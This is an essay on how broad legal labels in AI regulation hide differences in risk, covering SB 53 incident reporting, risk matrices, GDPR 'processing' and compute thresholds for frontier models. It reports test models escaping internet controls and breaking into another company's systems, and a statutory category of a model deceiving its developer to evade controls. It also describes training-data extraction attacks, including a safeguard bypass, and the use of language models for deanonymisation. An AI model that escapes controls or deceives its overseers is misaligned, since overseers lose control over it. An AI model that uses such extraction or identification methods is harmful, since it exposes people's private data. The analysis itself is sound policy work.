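# Coarse categories in AI risk frameworks and what they hide

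## How one label can cover very different risks

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and AI companies' own safety rules attach duties to categories such as "processing", "fine-tuning", "deployment" and "frontier model". Only those whose activities fall inside a category have to publish a document, run a test, install a safeguard or report an event. Yet activities in the same category can differ greatly in how much harm they do, and an activity outside it can be more dangerous than most of those inside.

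In July 2026, for example, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A state emergency-services official told legislators that this incident "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of the law's definition of such an incident and found a duty to report doubtful but not ruled out.

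### Labels, duties and proxies

The definition in the Californian law depends on a few technical terms. A model is the mathematical function at the core of an AI system. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Training sets the weights. Software runs the model on a great many examples or tasks and adjusts the weights a little each time so that the outputs score better.

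Legislators defined "critical safety incident" to cover four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from what the statute calls a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed.

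This label covers events of very different severity. The definition sets no minimum level of injury, so it includes a loss of control that bruises one person as well as one that kills sixty. It excludes the theft of a complete set of weights if nobody is hurt, even though the thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed, because a government would learn of mass casualties anyway. A spokesperson for the emergency-services office, however, told Mission Local that the law does not aim to inform the state of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

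The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave an influential account of why rules misfit in this way in his book *Playing by the Rules*, and summarised it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). Every rule generalises to serve a purpose, which Schauer calls its background justification. A minimum driving age is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. Nobody can test each applicant's sense of responsibility at reasonable cost, so the rule uses age as a proxy, a feature that is easy to check and is used in place of the one lawmakers care about.

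A rule based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases that do little harm, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do much harm. A minimum driving age does both, since it keeps a careful fifteen-year-old off the road and lets a reckless forty-year-old drive. Schauer's other example is a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed", which keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, lets in bears and pigs.

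For Schauer, the "no dogs" sign is a rule because officials follow its wording even in cases where the wording doesn't fit the sign's purpose. An official who always went by the purpose, admitting the guide dog and turning away the bear, would be deciding case by case, and the sign would be only a rule of thumb. Schauer treats these two ways of deciding as ends of a scale along which the size of the categories changes. Larger categories are more likely than smaller ones to be over- and under-inclusive.

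Schauer's reasons for tolerating the misfit largely concern power. A police officer told to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides only how fast a car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe. The Californian statute adds some practical reasons. Each year the state's Department of Technology must review which models and companies the law covers, aiming for definitions that are simple to apply, that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply to it, and that outsiders can verify. These aims favour proxies, and a definition could meet all of them while tracking harm rather badly.

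Officials can also repair one kind of misfit more easily than the other. Schauer notes that admitting the guide dog seems to take less authority than stretching the sign to cover bears, though he adds that this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. An agency can leave an over-inclusive duty unenforced in a harmless case. Imposing a duty on someone the legislature left out is a bolder step, and the emergency-services office did not take it after the break-in at Hugging Face.

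Company safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, have the same structure. The first version of the AI developer Anthropic's framework, since replaced, sorted models into numbered safety levels, each with its own precautions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats that document as a measuring instrument. Because nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, the company inferred a model's level from things it could observe, such as the model's scores on dangerous tasks and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A model could reach the third level either by substantially raising the risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or by showing a low-level ability to replicate on its own, although these dangers have little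 in common.

Kasirzadeh judges such an instrument by its validity (whether the level reflects the risk) and its reliability (whether different assessors would arrive at the same level). A proxy can be very reliable but have poor validity. For example, everyone who reads a birth certificate gets the same age, but age is a weak predictor of how that person drives. Kasirzadeh also points out that several models, each below the threshold, might together exceed it. Adjusting the levels would not solve this problem, because each label applies to a single model.

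### Measuring how coarse a label is

Statisticians have a standard way to divide the spread of a quantity into a part that categories reveal and a part that they hide. Let H be the expected harm of an activity, that is, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Then

Var(H) = Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)²

On the left, Var(H) is the variance of harm over all the activities under the label, which is the average squared distance of their harm from the overall mean, μ. On the right, k numbers the categories within the label, and Σ means "add up over all of them". Category k contains a share pₖ of the activities, and their harm has mean μₖ and variance σₖ². The first sum is the average variance inside the categories, and the second is the variance between their means.

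If nobody has divided the label, the second sum is zero and all the variance stays hidden. Dividing the label doesn't change the activities, so the total variance stays the same. A split can only move variance from the first sum to the second, and the more it moves, the more useful it is.

Suppose a label covers 1,000 activities, of which 990 have an expected harm of 1 each and ten have an expected harm of 500 each. The total expected harm is 5,990, or an average of 5.99 per activity. A duty imposes a burden of 4 on each activity it applies to and removes that activity's harm. Applying it to all 1,000 activities gives a net benefit of 5,990 − 4,000 = 1,990. Applying it only to the ten dangerous ones gives 5,000 − 40 = 4,960. The second approach gains 2,970 more because it avoids imposing a burden of 4 to prevent a harm of 1 in each of the 990 mild cases.

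Suppose the regulator instead splits the label by a feature that has nothing to do with harm, such as whether the company's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. Each half then holds 495 mild activities and five dangerous ones, the mean is 5.99 in both, and the duty is as worthwhile in one half as in the other. The split gains nothing. Most real features lie somewhere between this one and a perfect marker. Say that a rough proxy picks out 100 activities, eight of them dangerous:

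| Where the duty applies | Share of variance between categories | Harm removed | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, undivided | 0% | 5,990 | 4,000 | 1,990 |
| All 1,000, split by an unrelated feature | 0% | 5,990 | 4,000 | 1,990 |
| The 100 that a rough proxy picks out | 5.5% | 4,092 | 400 | 3,692 |
| The dangerous ten | 100% | 5,000 | 40 | 4,960 |

The rough proxy is wrong about 92 of the 100 activities it picks out and misses two of the ten dangerous ones. It moves only about a twentieth of the variance from within categories to between them. Yet it achieves 57 percent of the improvement that a perfect split would bring, because it frees 898 mild activities from a duty that was not worth its cost. The variance formula can help show where a label covers very different risks, but it is a poor guide to how much money or harm a given split will save. That depends on whether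 the split moves the average harm of some group below or above the cost of the duty. For example, a split into two halves, with six dangerous activities in one and four in the other, raises the variance between categories a little. But the average harms are about 7 and 5, both still above the duty's cost of 4, so the regulator would keep imposing the duty on both halves.

The same label can lead a regulator to do too much or too little, depending on what the duty costs. At a cost of 4 per activity, a duty on the whole category has a net benefit, and the regulator burdens 990 mild cases. At a cost of 7, it would have a net loss of 1,010. A regulator who could see only the label would then drop the duty, and the ten dangerous activities would continue without it, although a duty on those ten alone would still have a net benefit of 4,930. So people may complain that a rule is too heavy or too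 weak for the same reason, because the category is too wide for any single rule to suit it.

The arithmetic treats the activities as fixed, but companies can change them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper on AI regulation, argues that firms learn to design around regulatory categories by breaking a product into modules or rebranding it until it falls under a lighter rule, and that the harm then appears elsewhere. On this view, finer categories do not solve the problem. Paz reasons from the theory of complex systems and does not measure how often firms do this, but the example gives some idea of how many would have to do it before the narrower duty lost its advantage. If five of the ten dangerous activities lose the feature that marks them, a duty on the other five still gains 2,480, more than the duty on everyone. If six lose it, the gain falls to 1,984,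 slightly less than the duty on everyone. The objection is therefore serious for features that a company can change easily, and much less so for features closely tied to what makes the activity dangerous.

Two features of AI systems may track harm better than the labels now in use. The first is the output channel, meaning whether a system's output goes to a reader, into a tool or another program, into a decision about a person, or into the physical world. Attack code on a screen does nothing until somebody uses it, but it takes effect at once if the system can pass it to a program that runs it. The second is the optimisation target, meaning what training or ranking rewards, such as correct answers, user approval or time spent. Two chatbots with the same size and vocabulary may treat a lonely user quite differently if one was rewarded for accuracy and the other for long conversations. Evidence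 is needed to show whether either feature tracks harm better than a given label, and the answer may differ from one label to the next.

### What happens when people sort by risk directly

Regulators could sort activities by how risky they are instead of using proxies, but the risk matrices that many organisations use for this rank risks much less well than their users suppose. A risk matrix is a grid whose rows show how likely an event is and whose columns show how bad it would be. Each cell has a colour or a rating, and managers address the red cells first. Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids and reported their poor ranking of risks in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008).

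Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), which explains Cox's paper, begins with the smallest grid, which is two-by-two. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at one half, and risk is their product. An event in the upper half on both scales is "high", an event in the lower half on both is "low", and the rest are "medium". Two "high" events can therefore have risks of 0.26 and 0.99, and the risks of two "low" events can differ by a factor of a thousand. Cox calls it "range compression" when quantitatively very different risks get identical ratings.

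The grid can also put risks in the wrong order. An event with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 is rated "low", and its risk is about 0.2. An event with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium", but its risk is 0.045, less than a quarter as large. If events are spread evenly over the grid, a user can be certain of the ranking only when one event is "high" and the other is "low", which is the case for one pair in eight. According to Cox, typical matrices allow a correct and unambiguous comparison for less than 10 percent of randomly selected pairs of hazards. The remaining pairs are not all ranked wrongly. On the small grid, three pairs in eight are ties, and in the remaining half the higher-rated event is usually the riskier one, but the user can't tell when it isn't.

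The problem is worse when the more likely events are the less severe ones. Suppose the probability and severity of each event in a set add up to 0.75. An event with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is labelled "medium", with a risk of 0.065. Another, with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4, is labelled "low", with a risk of 0.14. Every "low" event in this set is riskier than every "medium" one, so a manager would do better to choose at random. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless", and Eight to Late points out that the situation is common. It also describes AI fairly well, because small mistakes are frequent and the disasters that legislators worry about are rare.

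*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses the categories of an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first machine loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second, but gets the milder rating under the standard.

Adding rows and columns reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Combinations of probability and severity that amount to the same risk lie on a curve, while the borders of the cells are straight lines, so some cells will always contain events that belong in neighbouring cells. Cox therefore required only that every event in a red cell be riskier than every event in a green one. Even under this modest requirement, no red cell can share an edge with a green cell, so the grid needs a third colour. With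 two similarly modest conditions added, a three-by-three grid has only one acceptable colouring, with green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

Reviewers writing in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, selected 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and showed one of their own, out of 527 that mentioned the method. Most of the 30 had inconsistently coloured cells, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Weather services still use matrices to decide on warnings. Taggart and Wilke (2025) proposed a new framework for them in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, partly because the existing ones can produce perverse warnings.

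Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, defended the method in the discussion under the post on Eight to Late. He objected that probability and impact are ranges of possible values, which nobody should multiply as if they were single numbers. His programme did not multiply them. Its engineers defined five levels on each scale in technical terms, separately for each class of risk, such as propulsion. The blog's author accepted the point but answered that few projects can afford such work. The spaceflight programme used finer categories, made by people who knew the machinery and had a strong reason to pay for the work.

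Labels such as "processing" and "fine-tuning" describe what a person does with data or a model, and the harm that follows can be almost anything. The labels include no estimate of how likely or how bad an event would be, whereas even a crude tool like a risk matrix starts from someone's estimate of both.

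## "Processing": one word for storing, training, inferring and disclosing

In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, "processing" covers an unusually wide range of acts. Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines it as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", and defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition lists thirteen examples, from collection and recording through storage, retrieval, use and disclosure to erasure or destruction. A clinic is therefore processing personal data whether it shreds a patient's file or posts it online.

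A lawyer's commentary, *Processing (Article 4(2) GDPR)*, points out that the list is only illustrative. An operation can count as processing whatever the organisation intended or knew, and once it does, the whole regulation applies. The organisation responsible, called the controller, needs a legal ground such as consent, and the person concerned can ask to see, correct or delete the data. Training an AI model and deducing facts about someone are not among the thirteen examples, but "use" is broad enough to cover both.

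### One sentence in a language model

ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models, which are AI models trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the data protection authority (DPA) of the German city of Hamburg, uses the example sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Suppose a former colleague of hers posts this sentence on a public forum and an AI company copies the forum.

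Collecting the sentence does Müller little harm, since anyone could already read it. But she probably doesn't know that the company has a copy, so she can't object. Storage adds the risk that someone steals the data or that staff misuse it, which is small for a public post but serious for a private chat or a medical record. If the colleague deletes the post, the company still has its copy.

For training, software cuts the sentence into tokens, short fragments of text that each have a number. The Hamburg authority shows eight of them, "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. Training then improves the model's prediction of each next token. After "gel", for instance, "ogen" completes the German word for "lied", while "b" completes the word for "yellow". No one reads the sentence at this stage. Müller mainly loses the chance to undo the training because, as the authority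 notes, nobody can adjust particular weights without risking that the whole model stops working properly.

After training, the model may have memorised the sentence and be able to reproduce it, in which case the accusation can reach people who have never heard of the forum. The model can also help someone deduce facts that Müller never stated. For example, a stalker might paste in her anonymous posts about commuting and ask where the writer lives. The answer could harm her even if the training data contained nothing about her.

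In the last step, a user asks who Mia Müller is, and the chatbot repeats the accusation, attaches it to a different Mia Müller, or makes up something worse. The harm also depends on who or what receives the answer. A curious neighbour may forget it, but a program that screens job applications may reject her because of it.

The GDPR uses "processing" for storing, training, inferring and disclosing alike. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, divided AI processing into a "development phase", before a model goes into use, and a "deployment phase" afterwards. Memorisation happens during development, but the harm it causes occurs during deployment.

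### How much the steps differ

Models memorise some of their training text, but very unevenly. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed 604 of them against the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data, including a real person's email signature. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages word for word with about $200 of queries.

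A model can't store everything it is trained on, though. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on random strings for *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store 28.8 billion bits. This averages about 0.002 bits per token of training text, or 0.015 bits for the eight tokens about Mia Müller.

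This average is a poor guide to any single passage. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., January 2026) tested whether four commercial chatbots would recite the first Harry Potter novel. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the book almost word for word after the team bypassed its safeguards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent without a bypass, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4 percent before refusing to continue. Models are more likely to memorise a passage the more often it appears in their training data, and a famous novel appears many times. A single forum post about Müller would most likely leave nothing that anyone could extract, but extraction would be much more likely if hundreds of sites had copied the accusation.

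Deducing unstated facts doesn't depend on repetition. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked language models to guess eight attributes of each writer, including age, income and place of birth. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses about 95 percent, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. People who had read the same profiles supplied the answer key, so the experiment measured the models' agreement with careful readers more than the truth of their guesses.

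GPT-4 is now an old model, and researchers have since moved from guessing people's attributes to identifying them. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, published by Lermen and colleagues in early 2026, tested whether a system built on language models could match accounts that belonged to the same person. One test linked accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In the most favourable setting, the system correctly matched 68 percent of users, and 90 percent of the matches it made were correct. The best method without a language model found almost no matches.

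Inventing information about a person is different from storing, inferring or disclosing it. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would make it more believable to anyone who knew him slightly. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. This single case doesn't show how often chatbots invent crimes.

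A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about the others. Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation rarer, but a stalker can still paste in someone's posts and use the model to guess personal details. A filter that blocks answers about one Norwegian doesn't protect anyone else from accusations in a chatbot's output.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

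Regulators disagree about whether memorisation means that a model's weights contain personal data. If the weights do contain it, just storing a copy of the model is processing, and everyone who stores one needs a legal ground. If they don't, the GDPR applies to the training data and the model's answers but not to the model itself.

The Hamburg DPA takes the second view. The EU's Court of Justice has treated internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each serves to identify a particular person or thing. The authority argues that a token such as "ller" does not do this, and that the weights record only how often fragments occur together. It also rejects the comparison with encrypted text, because no key would restore the training data in full. It concludes that people cannot demand that anyone correct or erase the model itself, and that unlawful training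 does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model. The victim of a false answer still has rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, because its single letters don't identify anyone either. The arrangement of the letters identifies Müller, and a model that reliably completes her name with her phone number has kept enough of it. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority also argues that extraction attacks fail this test because they take disproportionate effort and may be illegal under German law. It mentions the 200-dollar attack in a footnote and objects that the sum leaves out the researchers' skill and time and the work of checking the output against nine terabytes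 of text. The researchers needed that check to prove that ChatGPT had memorised the passages, but someone who wants Müller's phone number can check it by dialling.

The EDPB, asked by the Irish authority, answered the same question five months later that it depends on the model. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody intended it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. National authorities must judge this case by case, considering every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Some models, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, can never count as anonymous.

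In the EDPB's view, unlawful training can affect a model's later use. If a model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it but didn't develop it should have checked how the developer obtained that data. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the earlier violation shouldn't affect its use. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) also departs from the Hamburg view. When opening a consultation on AI models, the BfDI said that they can reproduce personal information from training data verbatim.

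The experiments fit the EDPB's answer better, since one commercial model reproduced nearly all of a novel and another only 4% of it. But the EDPB puts each whole model into one of two classes, and it requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant "for any data subject". One extractable phone number is therefore enough to make the entire model personal data, and a new attack could change a model's class overnight. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, proposes a finer test based on who writes the prompts and who can see the output, which comes close to classifying by output channel. Under this test, the same weights could be personal data in an open chatbot but not in a closed tool that only sorts invoices.

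### Naming the harms instead

*A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a 2006 paper by the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, offers a more detailed vocabulary. It groups sixteen harmful activities into four categories: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's private lives. Processing includes insecurity (poor protection of stored data), secondary use (using data for a new purpose without consent), and aggregation (combining scattered facts into a revealing whole). Disclosure of true facts belongs to the third category, as does distortion, the spreading of false or misleading ones.

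In these terms, copying the forum to train a model is secondary use, working out Müller's address from her posts is aggregation, and the Norwegian murder story is distortion. Each needs a different remedy. A correction helps against distortion but not against aggregation, where each post may be true and harmless on its own.

Solove went further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He mainly criticized giving extra protection to "sensitive" types of data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include health, religion, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone. He argued that so much ordinary data allows inferences about these matters that sensitive data can't be kept separate from other data, and that regulators can learn nothing useful by looking at data alone. A shopping list is innocuous in a supermarket's stock system, but an insurer could use it to guess at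 an illness. Solove would therefore make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of each use.

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that "processing" is meant only to decide whether the law applies, not to measure risk, and that a wide term leaves no gaps. A list of harmful operations written in 2016 would hardly have included training a language model. Latvia used a related argument against special rules for AI in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, warning that an exception for one technology could fragment the law and would undermine its neutrality between technologies. A wide term also leaves officials to excuse harmless cases, which Schauer considers the easier correction.

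On this view, the law itself grades processing through the requirements it sets. A controller must have a specific purpose and, in general, keep to it. Some controllers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. They must show that the interest is real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people affected don't outweigh it. The EDPB wants authorities to consider the kind of data, its source, the possible consequences of its use, and whether people know it is online. Processing likely to create a high risk requires an impact assessment beforehand, and special categories of data have stricter rules.

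This is a good answer for an organisation that knows what it will do with the data, such as a hospital building a tool to read X-rays. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, whose developer can't list the purposes that hundreds of millions of users will have. The special categories are the weakest of the grading tools, because a model can infer someone's illness from text that never mentions it. Impact assessments come closest to what Solove wants, but the company that hopes to go ahead writes them. The grading also begins only once an operation counts as processing. If the Hamburg authority is right, a company could store a model that can output private phone numbers, and none of these tests would apply until somebody used it.

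### The EU's plans for AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Another, Article 88c, would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to drop the new definition, warning of significantly weaker protection for individuals (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, they also considered Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest.

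The member states rejected the AI article in their April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) found in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that similar wording was back by 21 May. On 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and includes the AI article, now numbered 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. None of this is law yet, as the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and the institutions will negotiate after that.

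Article 88bis would put training and operation under one permission. In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that companies could do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI", including with old chats and with data about people who were never their customers. But legitimate interest includes a balancing test, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, concludes that this test would remain, along with the right to object. If authorities apply the test as strictly as before, the article will change little. The danger noyb describes would arise if they took the new wording as a sign that the test should normally favour AI companies.

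The member states' text does separate the steps elsewhere. Its exception for AI training would not let companies deliberately gather special-category data, and they would have to delete any they found in their training data. Where deletion is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This last duty concerns disclosure, so a company could meet it without anyone first settling whether the weights "contain" the data.

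A new Article 25a would do something similar for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. KIberblick reports that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, but would count again once it reached someone who can. The definition would then depend on a recipient's abilities, which are changing fast. A few years ago, a company that bought pseudonymised forum posts to train a model might have had no practical way to name their writers. With a system like the one Lermen and colleagues built, it might be able to name many of them.

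## "Frontier model": a line drawn by training compute

Legislators use the label "frontier model" for a few very powerful AI models. In several laws, a model belongs to this category if its training took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Engineers call this quantity training compute and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

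C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the software first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Training Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

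Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights would have needed 6 × 10²⁵.

Outsiders who know neither N nor D can estimate training compute from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The method's weak point is that they often have to guess how many chips a company used for one model, and for how long.

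Training compute appealed to regulators because it used to predict ability well. The 2020 OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) found that a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, fell by about 11 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. Models with a lower loss generally did better at exams, programming and many other tasks. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

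### The lines in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. But a provider may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

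California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same number President Biden used in a 2023 executive order, when no known model had reached it. According to the California Department of Technology, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as a "large frontier developer" and has to publish a safety framework.

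Unlike the EU, California gives no official the power to extend its law to a dangerous model below the compute threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also depends on that threshold, so if a company lost control of a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone died, the company would have no duty to report it.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's drafters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They left out models below the compute line, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings, reproduced in the legal database AGORA, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

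New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Frontier models that are not "frontier models"

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

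Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote the same day that these facts matter for regulation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the first run, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The disclosure would have had little legal meaning without that detail, because California also counts later training.

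The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework. But the duties for individual models, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to the Claude models below the line. Anthropic would have to document some models and not others, for reasons that might have little to do with their capabilities.

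The disclosure also weakens a practical argument for the line, that outsiders can verify it. Outsiders had been estimating Anthropic's compute for years and usually overestimated it. A regulator with access to the company's records could do better, but it could also examine other things in those records.

### Why compute predicts less than it did

Better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and compared the compute that different generations of models needed to reach the same level. It estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the European line.

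The gain may not be equal for everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, someone training with very little compute can't catch up just by copying the leaders' methods. A compute line would then still separate hobbyists from large companies, but it would be much worse at ranking the large companies' models.

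Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and ability, because it can add a lot of ability with little extra compute. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, a reasoning model that works through problems step by step before answering, cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3. The extra training changed the model's ability at mathematics and programming much more than its position relative to any legal compute threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best score on a general index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

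OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures show how much reinforcement learning can add. The table combines OpenAI's measurements of loss after pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) with scores on Anthropic's version of the same capabilities index. 机器之心 reports both sets from Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
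|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but came third in ability. A rule based only on compute from the first stage of training would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3. Californian law partly avoids this problem by including compute for reinforcement learning in the total, but it counts every operation equally, however much more ability an operation in reinforcement learning adds.

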